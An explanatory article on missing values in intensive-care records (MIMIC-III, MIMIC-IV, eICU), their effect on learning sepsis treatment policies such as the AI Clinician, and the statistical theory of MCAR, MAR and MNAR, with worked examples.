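# Missing data in clinical monitoring records and the risks of learning treatment policies from them

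## What intensive-care records contain and how a treatment policy is learned from them

Missing data in a clinical monitoring record are values that the record could hold but does not, such as a blood test that nobody ordered, a blood pressure that nobody wrote down, or a result that stayed in another computer system. Intensive-care records have many such gaps, even though intensive-care patients are among the most closely watched in a hospital. Many of the gaps reflect a clinician's judgement about what was worth measuring. Researchers use these records to predict which patients will deteriorate and to learn treatment policies. A policy is a rule that maps what the staff know about a patient at a given moment to a treatment. A program that learns a policy from incomplete records can recommend the wrong drug or dose.

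A patient with sepsis, a severe infection that has begun to damage the organs, might have a blood lactate of 3.8 mmol/L at six in the morning. Lactate tends to build up when tissues run short of oxygen, and a level above 2 is one of the signs of septic shock. The record then contains no lactate result for the next twelve hours. The doctor may have seen no reason to draw more blood because the patient was improving, the team may have been busy with a more urgent case, or the sample may have clotted. A program that has to recommend a dose at noon still needs a lactate value, and it may well recommend one dose if that value is 3.8 and another if it is a normal 1.2.

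Long gaps between measurements are common. *First-day lactate trajectories and subsequent in-hospital mortality in cardiogenic shock*, a study of patients whose hearts could not pump enough blood, found a measured lactate in 91% of the first six-hour windows after admission but in only 62% of the last six-hour windows of the first day. Nearly a third of the patients whose lactate stayed high had gone more than twelve hours without a new result, although a reader might expect doctors to test these patients most often.

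### Three public databases

Hospitals restrict access to their records, so much of the published work on learned treatment relies on a few collections that researchers can apply to use. *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016) presents records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a teaching hospital in Boston. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) adds later admissions to the same hospital. The two collections overlap from 2008 to 2012 but use different patient identifiers, so a researcher who trains on one and tests on the other may unknowingly test on patients from the training data. The third collection, eICU, comes from a remote-monitoring service run by the equipment maker Philips. *The eICU Collaborative Research Database, a freely available multi-center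 database* (Pollard, Johnson and colleagues, 2018) describes it as independent of MIMIC-III because the Boston hospital does not take part in the service.

| | MIMIC-III | MIMIC-IV | eICU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source | One Boston hospital | The same hospital | 208 US hospitals |
| Admissions | 2001–2012 | 2008–2019 | 2014–2015 |
| Unit stays | 53,423 (adults) | 73,181 (version 2.2) | 200,859 |
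| Vital signs | Nurse-verified, about hourly | About hourly | Five-minute medians from monitors, plus nurse charting |
| Free-text notes | Progress notes, discharge summaries, imaging reports | Discharge summaries, radiology reports | Removed for privacy |

MIMIC-IV has grown since that version: *M3*, a paper on querying clinical data through conversational language models, puts it at 94,458 intensive-care stays.

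The completeness of eICU records depends heavily on the hospital. In 96% of the hospitals, at least 80% of stays have laboratory results. But 89% of the hospitals contributed no microbiology data, largely because staff had to enter those results by hand. A missing microbiology result therefore reflects the hospital's software and workload much more than anything about the patient.

### What the record holds, and how often

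Bedside monitors produce the fastest stream of data. They track heart rate, breathing and blood oxygen continuously, but hospitals archive only a small part of the output. Pollard and colleagues explain that in eICU, the monitors supply a value every minute and the archive keeps the median of each five minutes, without human checking. Heart rate is available for 96% of patients. Pressure inside the skull, which requires a probe, is available for fewer than 1%, but those patients average more than 1,600 readings each. When a patient has no readings at all from a monitor stream, most likely nobody placed the sensor.

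Nurses usually chart vital signs about once an hour, more slowly than bedside monitors record them. Hospitals vary widely in how much of the monitor data they keep alongside the nurses' entries. Sadeghi, Hempel and colleagues (2024), in *Salzburg Intensive Care database (SICdb)*, compared MIMIC-IV, which comes from Boston, with an Austrian database from Salzburg. They counted 1.09 heart-rate values an hour in MIMIC-IV and 56.8 in the Austrian database, which has more because it keeps the monitors' minute-by-minute readings.

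Laboratory tests are done only when someone orders them, and *Feature Explanations in Recurrent Neural Networks for Predicting Risk of Mortality* gives a typical rate of one or two measurements per eight hours across MIMIC and eICU. In *Implicit bias in ICU electronic health record data*, Shi, Hubbard and colleagues (2025) looked at the first 24 hours of MIMIC-III stays by patients with an arterial line. Depending on the group of patients, they found averages of about 32 to 34 blood-pressure readings, 10 to 12 temperatures and fewer than three hematocrits (the share of the blood that consists of red cells). Nurses are supposed to chart vital signs hourly, so the study treated temperature as missing in any hour without a reading, which was about 15 of the 24 hours. Laboratory tests have no such schedule, so the study counted the tests that took place and did not define a missing one.

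Treatment records also have gaps. The medication table in eICU lists orders, and Pollard and colleagues warn that an order does not guarantee that the patient received the drug. Continuous infusions, including vasopressors, are in a separate table, to which only 152 of the 208 hospitals contributed. The Boston hospital that supplied the MIMIC-IV records introduced barcode scanning of each dose at the bedside between 2014 and 2016, so the later records document administration far better than the earlier ones. If a drug does not appear in a record, the patient may not have received it, or the record may be incomplete.

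Notes arrive least regularly. A radiologist writes a report when there is a scan to read, and a discharge summary comes at the end of the stay, too late to guide treatment. Timing also complicates the other streams. MIMIC-IV stores both the time a bedside measurement applied and the time staff validated it. Blood test results can arrive hours after the sample is drawn, so a program that reads values by sampling time uses results the doctor did not yet have.

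### Learning a policy from past records

Sepsis has become the standard test case for learned treatment policies. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of how clinicians respond to AI treatment advice, describes the two therapies involved. Intravenous fluids maintain the patient's fluid balance, and vasopressors, drugs such as norepinephrine, maintain blood pressure. Doctors disagree about how much of each a given patient needs and when to start. They revisit the decision every few hours, and its benefit or harm may not show until days later.

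Reinforcement learning suits this kind of problem. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) describes it as a set of tools for optimising sequences of decisions for long-term outcomes. The *state* is a summary of the patient at one moment, including values such as blood pressure, lactate, age and urine output. The *action* is the treatment for the next few hours. The *reward* is a number that scores what follows, commonly positive for survival and negative for death. A policy assigns an action to every state. The *behaviour policy* is the way the clinicians in the records chose treatments. Nobody wrote it down as a rule, so analysts estimate it, for example by counting how often clinicians took each action in each state.

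The central quantity is *Q*(*s*, *a*), the expected total of future rewards for a patient who is in state *s*, receives action *a* now and gets the policy's choices from then on. For the best possible policy it satisfies the Bellman equation:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = E[ *r* + *γ* · max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) ]

Here *r* is the immediate reward and *s*′ is the next state. The maximum is over the actions *a*′ available in *s*′, and E averages over the possible next states. The discount factor *γ*, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. This carries the final outcome back to earlier decisions, one step at a time.

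To illustrate the equation with invented numbers, suppose that septic patients with low blood pressure and a lactate near 3.8 who received a small vasopressor dose moved to a stable state worth 60 in 70% of cases, and to a worse state worth −20 in the rest. With no immediate reward and *γ* = 0.99, *Q* for the small dose is 0.99 × (0.7 × 60 − 0.3 × 20), or about 35.6. If the patients who got no vasopressor split evenly between the same two states, *Q* for no drug is 0.99 × (0.5 × 60 − 0.5 × 20) = 19.8, so the learned policy gives the drug. Both values are calculated from patients with a recorded lactate near 3.8, whether it was measured five minutes earlier or is a twelve-hour-old value filling a gap.

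In most applications, a reinforcement-learning program tries actions and learns from the results. This trial and error is harmless in chess but could harm patients with sepsis, so researchers use *offline reinforcement learning*, which learns a policy for repeated decisions from past records only.

The same restriction makes the finished policy hard to judge, because the records only show what happened under the behaviour policy. If the new policy would have started a vasopressor at noon and the doctor did not, the records don't show what the drug would have done. *Off-policy evaluation* estimates from past records how well a policy would do if clinicians followed it, so that researchers can test the policy before it is used on patients.

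### The AI Clinician

The most prominent system of this kind is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) built from 17,083 MIMIC-III admissions and described in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care*. They tested it on 79,073 admissions from the larger Philips repository that also supplied eICU. Patients counted as septic if there was evidence of organ dysfunction and their doctors had both prescribed antibiotics and sent a sample for culture, so the data included only patients whose doctors already suspected infection. The team excluded patients whose doctors had withdrawn treatment. They also excluded 331 of the 459 units in the Philips data because their records of fluids and vasopressors were too sparse, and a patient with no recorded drug might still have received one.

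For each patient, Komorowski and colleagues extracted 48 variables over up to 72 hours around the onset of sepsis. They divided the record into four-hour steps and averaged or summed the values within each step. They first filled gaps by carrying forward the last recorded value of the same variable, up to a time limit that differed by variable, and defended this as close to how clinicians think. In MIMIC-III, they then filled the remaining gaps with values from similar cases, because the next algorithm could not handle missing values. Their article describes no missingness indicator, a yes/no variable that marks whether a value was measured or filled in.

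The algorithm grouped the four-hour summaries into 750 clusters and used these as the states. The actions were the 25 combinations of five fluid levels and five vasopressor levels, with "none" as the lowest level of each. The reward at the end of each record was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if the patient had died, with *γ* set at 0.99. The team counted how often each action led from one state to another, discarded transitions seen fewer than five times, and solved for the policy with the highest expected reward. They repeated the procedure 500 times with different clusterings and kept the policy with the highest lower confidence bound on its estimated value.

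On the Philips data, where the outcome was death in hospital instead of 90-day mortality, the median estimated value was 84.5 for the AI policy and 56.9 for the clinicians. The AI policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors had given. Under it, patients would have received vasopressors 30% of the time instead of 17%. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones. The team concluded that the value of the AI's choices was "on average reliably higher" than that of the clinicians' choices.

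Discounting shrinks a survivor's +100 reward to between 84 and 88 over a record of fourteen to eighteen steps, about the length of these records. An estimate of 84.5 therefore implies that very few patients would die under the policy, in a population where 16.4% died in hospital. Such a large improvement from adjusting two treatments would be very surprising, and it is at least as reasonable to suspect the estimate.

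Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, objected among other things that their re-creation of the AI Clinician left dangerously low blood pressure untreated. The original developers replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) that they had offered a proof of concept, "nowhere near ready" to direct drug doses. They granted that four-hour time steps were "quite coarse" and called them a first compromise between the data available and the ability to follow sudden changes. Liang, Pan and Xiong (2026), in *Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative Missingness*, still use four-hour steps over 72 hours for sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, MIMIC-IV and eICU, although their model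 also takes in when and how often staff measured each variable.

The missing lactate value would affect every stage of such a system. A doctor decides against a blood test. An analyst fills the gap with the morning's 3.8 and divides the day into four-hour steps, so the afternoon data look like new measurements from a patient who is not improving. In the learning stage, the patient's eventual recovery counts in favour of whatever treatment accompanied that apparent state. Off-policy evaluation then scores the resulting policy on records that contain the same kind of filled-in values. If the score is good, a hospital may use the policy on new patients, whose doctors may order lactate tests more or less often than the doctors in the records did.

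## How clinical decisions determine what gets measured

A twelve-hour gap in a patient's lactate results can have several causes, some of which imply opposite things about the patient, and the record seldom shows which one applies. Kervezee, Dashti and colleagues (2024) point out in *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* that hospital records document what happened and when, but not why.

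Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, divide missing values into those that someone observed but did not document and those that nobody observed because the observation was unnecessary or impossible. Sharafoddini, Dubin and colleagues (2019), in *A New Insight Into Missing Data in Intensive Care Unit Patient Profiles*, sort them by whether staff intended to collect them. Both of these simple schemes can put a recovering patient and a dying patient in the same category, because neither patient needs another blood test.

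### Routes to a missing value

Often a test is missing because the doctor expected a normal result. If the patient is awake and their blood pressure is stable without drugs, another lactate test would probably come back normal and would not change treatment. Such a gap suggests that the patient is doing well. This inference is safer when the last lactate was normal than when it was 3.8 mmol/L, since most doctors would want to repeat the test to see a raised lactate come down.

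Doctors also stop ordering tests once they and the family agree that treatment can no longer save the patient, and staff may switch off the bedside monitor. Care then focuses on relieving pain and breathlessness, and no reading would change it. The patient may die within hours or days, yet the laboratory section of the record can look just like that of someone about to go home. The AI Clinician's developers excluded patients whose doctors had withdrawn treatment, which removes some of these cases, but only those an analyst can recognise from the record.

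Other gaps come from the testing schedule. Kervezee and colleagues explain that hospitals routinely collect blood in the early morning so that results are ready for rounds three to four hours later. If a patient has a potassium result from 5 am but none from 3 pm, like most patients on the unit, the gap suggests only that nobody saw a reason to order an extra test. A 3 pm test would be more informative, because somebody would have had to decide that the patient needed it.

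Staff sometimes take a measurement and never chart it. A nurse may read a blood pressure off the monitor and be called to another bed before recording it. The reading could go uncharted because the patient was so stable that one more normal value seemed unimportant, or because the patient was collapsing and nobody was free to chart it. Even a few errors in the record can matter a good deal. In *Bias Associated with Mining Electronic Health Records*, Hripcsak, Knirsch and colleagues (2011) tried to reproduce a pneumonia study from electronic records, using a study that already had a trustworthy reference standard. A naive extraction came close to the standard, but errors in a minority of cases shifted the mortality figure substantially.

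Readings are also lost when probes slip off as nurses turn a patient, samples clot, or analysers break down. Most of these losses have little to do with how ill the patient is, but some do. Confused patients pull off their sensors, and a finger probe may fail to find a pulse when shock has cut the blood flow to the hands. A run of missing oxygen readings may then be a sign of the deterioration that the probe is meant to detect.

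Finally, a value may be absent because the patient had left. In the treatment model of Liang and colleagues, a record stops at death or discharge, and later steps contain no measurements or treatments. Sharafoddini and colleagues' day-by-day study of MIMIC-III included 32,618 patients on the first day, 20,381 on the second and 13,670 on the third, mostly because patients went to an ordinary ward or home. Hospital mortality among those remaining rose from 11.0% to 13.6% and then 16.2%, but it could have risen without any patient becoming sicker. Subtracting the second day's figures from the first day's shows that 12,237 patients had no second day in the analysis. Most of them survived, but 817, about one in fifteen, died in hospital.

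The effects of these causes can cancel out in an average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 patients have no lactate result for twelve hours. Of these, 85 are recovering and 2% of them will die, 10 are receiving comfort care and 95% of them will die, and 5 had samples that clotted and 16% of them will die. The expected number of deaths is 1.7 + 9.5 + 0.8 = 12. If 12% of the patients who did have a result also die, an analyst who compares the two groups will conclude that a missing lactate is uninformative, even though it reflects a low risk of death in 85 of the patients and a high risk in 10. Other entries may help distinguish these patients, such as a morphine infusion that started just as the vasopressor stopped. Statisticians' formal categories of missing data are based on whether the recorded data can do this well enough.

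### Sicker patients have fuller records

If doctors mostly skip tests on patients who look well, sicker patients should have more data. Rusanov and colleagues checked this with 10,000 patients who had anaesthesia at a New York medical centre or one of two affiliated hospitals. They measured health by the grade that an anaesthetist gives after assessing the patient in person, because it did not depend on how complete the record was. The grades ran from 1 for a healthy person to 4 for someone with severe disease that constantly threatens life. They then counted the days in the previous year on which each patient had at least one laboratory result.

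Patients with grade 4 had 5.05 times as many such days as patients with grade 1, after adjustment for age, sex, diagnosis, procedure and the type and urgency of the admission. The ratio was 3.38 for grade 3 and 1.47 for grade 2. For days with medication orders, the grade 4 ratio was higher, at 6.85. A study that includes only patients with plenty of data will therefore tend to select sick ones.

Patients with more data are not always sicker, though. Patients whose main diagnosis related to pregnancy or childbirth averaged 6.3 days with laboratory results, compared with 5.2 for patients with diseases of the circulation, presumably because antenatal care includes scheduled blood tests. Rusanov and colleagues left out the small group of grade 5 patients, whom the anaesthetist did not expect to survive without the operation, so their result describes how testing rises with illness but not whether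 it falls again near death.

In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) studied 272 laboratory tests and three-year survival among 669,452 patients treated during one year at two Boston hospitals, in clinics and emergency departments as well as on the wards. For 233 of the tests (86%), having the test on record, whatever its result, was significantly associated with survival after adjustment for age, sex and race. For 211 of these, patients who had the test were more likely to die. Some of the largest differences were for blood gases, which doctors measure when they worry about breathing or circulation. For the other 22, patients who had the test were more likely to survive. These included cholesterol and prostate-specific antigen, which doctors at the two hospitals typically ordered at routine check-ups.

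Agniel and colleagues compared how well the results of a test and its timing predicted survival. For each patient and each test, they picked one result at random and noted the hour, the day of the week and the time since the previous test of the same kind. One model used the chosen result and the previous one, and another used only the timing. For 174 tests, at least one of these models predicted survival better than age, sex and race alone. The timing model predicted survival better than the results model for 118 of these tests (68%).

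The white blood cell count is a common test for infection. Among patients with a normal count at 4 am, 85.4% were alive three years later, compared with 93.0% of patients with an abnormally low count at 4 pm and 91.4% of those with an abnormally high count at 4 pm. Doctors seldom see healthy people in the middle of the night, so a blood test at that hour usually means that someone was worried about the patient or that the patient was already in hospital.

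The 68% figure does not carry over directly to intensive care, because most of the patients in the study were never in an intensive-care unit and the hour of a test partly separates inpatients from outpatients. Agniel and colleagues found that the setting explained some, but not all, of the association between hour and survival. In a unit where everyone has blood drawn before dawn, the hour is probably less informative and the fact that a test was unscheduled more so. The figure also depends on knowing when the previous test was done. When the models had data from only one test, the result was the best single predictor for 106 of 248 tests and the hour for 104.

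Lactate was one of the tests whose results predicted survival better than their timing did. Others were troponin, a marker of heart damage, and the oxygen and carbon dioxide levels in arterial blood. For all of these tests, a model that used both results and timing predicted survival best. A treatment policy for sepsis therefore needs the lactate value, not just the time it was measured.

### Predicting death from the gaps alone

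Sharafoddini and colleagues studied the same effect in intensive care. For 36 common laboratory tests in MIMIC-III, they created indicators of whether each test was missing on each of the first three days. They then tested how well these indicators predicted death without the test results.

The AUROC measures accuracy as the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In one logistic regression, indicators of which tests the staff ran were enough on their own to predict death within 30 days of discharge with an AUROC of 0.68. Across all the models and days, the indicators averaged 0.60, while SAPS-II, a standard severity score that combines vital signs, laboratory results, age and chronic disease, averaged 0.64. The two together averaged 0.73. Knowing which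 tests the staff ran therefore adds predictive information that a conventional score lacks, although it is a weak predictor on its own.

Gaps tend to come in blocks because doctors order many tests as panels. Bilirubin and three liver enzymes were almost always present together or absent together. Of the 36 indicators of missingness on the first day, those for these four tests had the strongest associations with death, though even these were small. Doctors order the liver panel when they suspect a liver problem, so a missing bilirubin value mostly means they did not suspect one. Sharafoddini and colleagues note that clinicians order very different tests for similar symptoms, so a model that uses the indicators also learns those clinicians' opinions and biases.

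They also report that gaps became more informative as the stay went on. When an automatic procedure chose the most useful predictors of death in hospital, indicators made up 47% of its choices on the first day and 62% on the third. They suggest that first-day testing follows a protocol, with everyone getting much the same tests, and that later testing follows clinical need. This is plausible, but the percentages are weak evidence for it because the number of indicators chosen fell, from 29 to 24. Their share rose because the procedure dropped measured values faster, from about 33 to about 15. Over the same three days, the correlation between a patient's share of missing tests and the severity score weakened from −0.32 to −0.23.

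### A daily rhythm that came partly from sampling

Uneven measurement can also create patterns that look biological. In *Circadian rhythm of blood glucose values in critically ill patients*, Egi, Bellomo and colleagues (2007) analysed 208,362 glucose readings from 8,307 intensive-care patients in four hospitals. In every hospital, average glucose varied with the time of day, and readings around 6 am were below the daily average. The difference between the lowest and highest periods ranged from 0.22 to 0.95 mmol/L across the hospitals. The team described this pattern as a circadian rhythm, a cycle driven by the body's internal clock.

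Later the same year, another group showed that the rhythm came at least partly from more intensive sampling of sicker patients, as Kervezee and colleagues recount. In a hypothetical unit with two patients, one is stable, with a glucose of 6 mmol/L all day, and the nurse checks it once, at 6 am. The other has a glucose of 10 mmol/L all day, and the nurse checks it every three hours. The readings average 8 at 6 am and 10 at 3 pm, when only the sicker patient is measured. The unit appears to have a daily swing of 2 mmol/L, although neither patient's glucose changed.

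A time-weighted average corrects for this by counting each reading for the whole period until the next one. The stable patient's single 6 then counts all day, and the average in the example is 8 at every hour. When the researchers weighted real readings this way, the effect of time of day became much smaller. The method assumes that the stable patient's glucose stayed near 6 between checks, and the record contains no readings that could confirm this.

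Uneven sampling explained only part of the apparent daily rhythm in blood glucose. In *Daily variation in blood glucose levels during continuous enteral nutrition*, Hiemstra, Stenvers and colleagues (2024) analysed 207,647 readings from 6,929 patients in MIMIC-IV, all taken during continuous tube feeding so that mealtimes could not produce the rhythm. They adjusted for age, sex, diabetes, the amount of carbohydrate in the feed, and treatment with insulin, sugar solutions and steroids. Glucose still peaked at 9.6 mmol/L at 10 am and fell to 8.6 mmol/L at 2 am, and the pattern persisted when they grouped patients by how often staff had tested them. A real rhythm therefore probably exists, and uneven sampling distorted the early estimates of it. More readings would not have separated the two effects, because raw hourly averages combine them.

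### Separating the pattern of testing from the results

Liang and colleagues found the same link between monitoring and severity in the newer MIMIC-IV data. Patients who were monitored more intensively were more likely to die in hospital, almost certainly because staff watch the sickest patients most closely and not because the monitoring harmed them. Sicker patients were also more likely to have a written note available at any given point and to receive a new one within the next four hours. The meaning of a gap still depends on the type of data. Nurses chart vital signs routinely, but laboratory tests need an order, so four hours without a blood pressure is much more unusual than four hours without a lactate. A program that treats the two gaps alike will misinterpret at least one of them.

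A model may predict well from laboratory data because of the test results, the pattern of testing, or both. Sullivan, Barker and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *Comparing conventional and Bayesian workflows for clinical outcome prediction modelling*, which used data from 756 COVID-19 patients from hospitals in south-west England. To judge how well a single blood test predicted death or transfer to intensive care, they included only patients who had taken that test, because the decision to order it could otherwise distort the answer. For models that combined many tests, they kept all the patients and made "Test not taken" a category alongside others such as normal and severe. Results from the first approach apply only to the kind of patient whom doctors chose to test, while the second approach mixes the doctor's judgement with the patient's blood chemistry.

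*Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* (Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to separate the information in test results from the information in doctors' decisions to order tests. The team trained a neural network on nearly 2.8 million laboratory measurements from 3,905 patients in Munich with multiple myeloma (a blood cancer) or ovarian cancer. The network predicted which of 162 complications would newly appear in a patient's record within two years. To remove much of the testing pattern from the input, the team restricted the data to 39 routine tests, averaged repeat tests from the same day, and filled every gap. The input therefore did not show which tests a doctor had ordered on a given day, but it still included how many days had measurements and how far apart they were.

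The full network reached an average AUROC of 0.734. A control model given only the number of measurements and the period they covered reached 0.649. When Lübberstedt and colleagues shuffled the tests, so that a potassium value might appear in place of a haemoglobin value, the network's score fell to 0.57. They conclude that the predictions depend on the identity and values of the tests, not on test ordering.

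The shuffling result supports the view that the values matter. But the control model still achieves almost two thirds of the full network's advantage over guessing, even though it contains no medical results. The shuffled network scored worse than the control model, although it still had access to the number and spacing of the measurement days. Perhaps it had never relied much on that information, or perhaps the scrambled values obscured it. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

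Lübberstedt and colleagues point out that cancer patients have fixed panels of tests at nearly every visit. A sodium result therefore usually reflects the standard panel rather than a doctor's concern about sodium. Intensive-care doctors also use panels, but they add single tests such as lactate whenever a patient worries them, so the pattern of testing may well account for more of a model's accuracy in intensive care than in cancer care.

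## The three missing-data mechanisms and what each permits

Statisticians classify missing data by what affects the probability that a value is missing. Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, laid the foundation for this by showing when an analyst can ignore the process that caused the gaps. For a missing lactate measurement, that depends on whether the rest of the record accounts for the doctor's decision not to test.

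Let *Y* stand for every value the record could hold, including those nobody measured, and let *R* be the pattern of which values are present. A particular pattern *r* splits *Y* into a recorded part, *Y*obs, and an unrecorded part, *Y*mis. Data are missing completely at random (MCAR) if the chance of the pattern has nothing to do with any of the values:

P(*R* = *r* | *Y*) = P(*R* = *r*)

Data are missing at random (MAR) if the chance may vary with the recorded values but, given those, does not vary with the unrecorded ones:

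P(*R* = *r* | *Y*) = P(*R* = *r* | *Y*obs)

If the chance still depends on *Y*mis after the analyst has taken *Y*obs into account, the data are missing not at random (MNAR).

The name "missing at random" (MAR) is misleading, because the gaps in MAR data can follow a strong and deliberate pattern. For example, doctors might test lactate in every patient with low blood pressure and in a tenth of the others. The missing lactates are still MAR if the decision to test depends only on blood pressure, which is always recorded. Which values are missing is random only among patients with the same recorded data.

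*Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (Mohan and Pearl, 2018) draws these distinctions as diagrams. Each variable is a point, arrows run from causes to effects, and every incompletely recorded variable has an extra point for whether its value is missing. If no arrow leads into the extra point, the data are MCAR. If arrows come only from variables recorded for every patient, such as age, the data are MAR. If an arrow runs from the lactate level to the extra point for lactate, or an unrecorded cause affects both, the data are MNAR.

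Johnson, Ghassemi and colleagues (2016) give intensive-care examples in *Machine Learning and Decision Support in Critical Care*. A broken laboratory machine produces MCAR gaps. Their MAR example is troponin, which helps to diagnose a heart attack at first but may be of little interest afterwards. This is MAR only if the first result and the rest of the record explain why the doctor stopped testing. If the doctor stopped because the patient looked better, and nobody charted that, the missing later troponin values are probably MNAR. Johnson and colleagues suspect MNAR may be the most common mechanism, since doctors skip many tests they expect to come back normal.

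### One intensive-care unit under three testing rules

In an invented example, a unit has 1,000 patients. Lactate is 5 mmol/L in 400 of them and 1.5 mmol/L in the other 600, so the true mean is 2.90 mmol/L. High lactate occurs in 320 of the 500 patients with low blood pressure and 80 of the 500 with normal pressure. Blood pressure is recorded for every patient. An analyst wants the mean lactate of the whole unit but has only the results of tests that doctors ordered.

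Under MCAR, a faulty analyser loses 40% of the samples regardless of whose they are. The remaining 600 results include about 240 high and 360 normal ones, and their mean is 2.90 on average, though any one equipment failure might give 2.85 or 2.95 by chance. The estimate is unbiased but less precise than it would have been with all the samples.

Under MAR, doctors test 90% of patients with low pressure and 30% of those with normal pressure. That yields 450 results from the low-pressure group (288 high, 162 normal) and 150 from the normal-pressure group (24 high, 126 normal). The mean of all 600 is 3.32, which is too high because patients with low pressure supply three quarters of the results but make up only half of the unit.

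The analyst can correct this with inverse probability weighting, which gives each observed case a weight of one over its chance of being observed. With *X* for blood pressure and *n* for the number of patients, the estimate is

mean = (1/*n*) × Σ *Y* / P(tested | *X*), summed over the tested patients

A low-pressure patient with a result gets a weight of 1/0.9, or 1.11, and a normal-pressure patient with a result gets 1/0.3, or 3.33. The 450 low-pressure results now represent 500 patients with a mean of 3.74, and the 150 normal-pressure results represent 500 patients with a mean of 2.06. The overall mean is again 2.90. The analyst can calculate both testing rates from the record, which shows how many patients in each blood-pressure group have a result.

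In the MNAR case, doctors decide whom to test by looking for cold, mottled skin, which suggests poor circulation and which nobody in this unit charts. They test 90% of the high-lactate patients and 30% of the normal-lactate patients, whatever their blood pressure. This produces 360 high and 180 normal results, with a mean of 3.83. Because blood pressure is related to lactate, weighting by it lowers the estimate to 3.61, still far above the true mean of 2.90. Within each blood-pressure group, patients with results have higher lactates on average than patients without, and no weight based on blood pressure can remove that difference.

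| | MCAR | MAR | MNAR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share with a result | 60% of everyone | 90% if pressure is low, 30% if normal | 90% if lactate is high, 30% if normal |
| Number of results | 600 | 600 | 540 |
| Mean of the results | 2.90 | 3.32 | 3.83 |
| Mean after weighting by blood pressure | 2.90 | 2.90 | 3.61 |

### When an analyst can ignore the mechanism

Weighting requires a model of how doctors choose whom to test. Rubin's result is that under MAR an analyst can often do without one. Suppose a model with parameters *θ* describes lactate and blood pressure in the unit, and another with parameters *φ* describes testing. The likelihood, which measures how well a choice of parameters fits the record, has to average over the values nobody measured:

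*L*(*θ*, *φ*) = ∫ *f*θ(*Y*) · Pφ(*R* = *r* | *Y*) d*Y*mis

Under MAR, the testing probability is the same for every possible value of *Y*mis, so it comes out of the integral:

*L*(*θ*, *φ*) = Pφ(*R* = *r* | *Y*obs) · *f*θ(*Y*obs)

Only the second factor contains *θ*, so the best-fitting values of *θ* are the same whether or not the analyst models the testing. This property is called *ignorability*. It also requires *θ* and *φ* to be distinct, meaning that no value of one rules out any value of the other. In a Bayesian analysis, their priors must be independent as well.

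Rubin describes these as the weakest general conditions under which ignoring the missing-data process always leads to correct inferences. *Missing at random, likelihood ignorability and model completeness* (2004) gives examples, for particular models, of mechanisms that are ignorable without being MAR. An analyst would need a good reason to believe that the missing values in a hospital's records arose from such a mechanism.

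Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) warn in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* that practitioners may take ignorability as broad permission to forget that some data are missing. In the MAR example, an analyst who drops the 400 untested patients and averages the rest gets 3.32. Ignorability lets the analyst leave out the model of the doctors' choices, but the analysis must still include the untested patients' blood pressures. They show that half of the unit has normal pressure, which the likelihood method must take into account to reach 2.90. This method also needs a reasonable model of how lactate relates to blood pressure, which weighting doesn't require.

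Seaman and colleagues also found that the literature used "MAR" for two different conditions. Rubin's original definition, which they call *realised* MAR, concerns only the gaps and recorded values that actually occurred. Most later authors use *everywhere* MAR, which requires the equation to hold for every pattern and every set of values that could have occurred. This difference once led Daniel Heitjan and Peter Diggle to disagree about a dataset with no gaps. Heitjan described a variable that might have been missing for some people but happened to be present for all of them, and said the data were MAR. Diggle replied that they were not, because the chance of observing the variable depended on its value.

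Bias and the coverage of confidence intervals describe how a method performs over repeated samples, with different patients and different gaps in the data. The usual guarantees about them therefore assume the stronger condition, everywhere MAR.

### Why the record cannot distinguish MAR from MNAR

In the example's MNAR record, 288 of the 500 low-pressure patients have a high lactate result, 54 have a normal one and 158 have none. For the 500 normal-pressure patients, the counts are 72, 126 and 302. A second unit with MAR data could produce the same counts, apart from rounding. In that unit, 603 of the 1,000 patients have high lactate, 421 of them with low blood pressure and 182 with normal pressure, and the true mean is 3.61. Its doctors decide whom to test by blood pressure alone, testing 68.4% of the low-pressure group and 39.6% of the normal-pressure group.

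The two units differ by about 200 high-lactate patients, all among those without a result. No statistical test on the record can distinguish the units. A million more patients from the same unit would not help, because both explanations would fit their records equally well.

Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008) proved in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart* that for any MNAR model an analyst has fitted, there is a MAR model that fits the record exactly as well. Their construction keeps the MNAR model's description of the recorded values and of how often each pattern of gaps occurs. It replaces the description of the unrecorded values with the one that MAR implies, which is that they follow the same distribution as in all patients with the same recorded data. The two models therefore differ only in their predictions for the gaps. An analyst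 can still test MAR against MNAR within a chosen family of models, for example by assuming that lactate follows a bell curve, but the result then depends on that assumption, which the record cannot confirm for the missing values.

Mohan and Pearl show that one version of MAR can be refuted when two or more variables have gaps. In this version, no incompletely recorded variable may influence any of the gaps. For example, lactate and bilirubin might have gaps while blood pressure is always recorded. Among patients with the same blood pressure and a lactate result, the lactate level should then be unrelated to whether a bilirubin result is present. An analyst can check this directly. If lactate levels differ between patients with and without a bilirubin result, this version of MAR is false. If they do not differ, it may still be false, because the check leaves out patients who have no lactate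 result.

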